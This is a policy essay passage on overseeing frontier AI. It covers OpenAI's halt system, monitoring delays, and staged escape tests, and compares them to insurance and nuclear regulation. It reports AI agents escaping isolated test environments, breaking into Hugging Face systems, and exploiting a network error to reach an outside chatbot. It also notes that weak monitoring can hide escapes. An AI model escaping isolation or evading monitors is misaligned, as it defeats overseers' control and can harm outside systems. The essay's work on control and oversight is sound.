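OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company tries to do this. OpenAI trains its models to behave as intended, isolates them, blocks dangerous actions and monitors what the models do. It tightened these protections after its models got out of an isolated test environment in July and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

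The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes a smaller incident on 20 September, in which an agent in training exploited a network configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job about two and a half hours after that.

OpenAI now has a central halt system that, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself fails. The 35 seconds don't include the time taken to decide, so if deciding caused most of the delay in September, a faster switch alone would have saved little time. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's system now pauses the work automatically if a research model reaches the internet, which removes the human delay for that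 kind of event.

The delay matters more as developers run more agents at once. OpenAI has used 10,000 together on a single mathematics problem, according to 日本時事新聞. That many agents do nearly three years of one agent's work in two and a half hours, and about four days of it in 35 seconds.

Unauthorised internet access is a promising intervention level because it is easy to define and can happen long before any serious harm. A level based on a model's capabilities could trigger intervention even earlier. Google reported in 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had crossed an "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks, which is below the level Google considers critical, and the company sped up its work on safeguards. Newman and colleagues welcomed the disclosure but found it chilling that Google alone had chosen the threshold and decided whether the model crossed it.

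A lack of evidence could also be a trigger, even without an accident or a dangerous test result. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities emerge at each level and make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors. OpenAI has already held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to EconoTimes.

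All these signals are cruder than a solvency ratio. An insurer whose ratio falls from 150% to 110% has clearly moved closer to ruin. Nobody knows how much closer to catastrophe a developer is after one escape. Counting escapes could even reward bad monitoring, since a developer that misses half of its escapes would report fewer and look safer.

Regulators could reduce that problem by staging escapes and checking whether the monitors notice. If the monitors catch 60 out of 60, the 3/n rule puts the share they miss below 5%, at least for escapes like the staged ones. Insurance supervisors have no equivalent test, since they can't stage a one-in-200 year. OpenAI already has teams of its own models try to break through its barriers, though a more capable model might find a way out that none of them tried.

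Someone also has to decide when work may resume. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. An outside regulator could not have acted as fast as an automatic halt, but it would have had time to review the restart. When Britain's nuclear regulator withdraws a licence because a plant is too dangerous, the operator must reduce the risk and get a new safety case approved before restarting the reactor.
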